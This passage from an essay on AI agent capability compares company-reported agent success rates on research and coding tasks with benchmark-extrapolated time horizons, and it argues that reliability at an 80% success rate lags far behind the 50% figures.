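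Companies' data on their own work suggest that reliability is the larger problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to figures that OpenAI released two months later, its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

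At an 80% success rate, the lengths are much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with a time horizon of 26.7 hours extrapolated from models' general benchmark scores. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies 80% horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam matches the models more closely, the extrapolated horizons are still 33 and 41 times the companies' figures.

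The comparison is too harsh, because real requests are sometimes vague or impossible, while METR chooses tasks that people can complete. If nobody could do 15% of the requests, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. That could greatly shorten the 80% horizon while affecting the 50% horizon much less. Still, OpenAI's two results are consistent with each other. Its agents succeed nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours but are reliable only on tasks of around 15 minutes. The ratio is at least ten, close to what METR found for Claude Opus 4.5.
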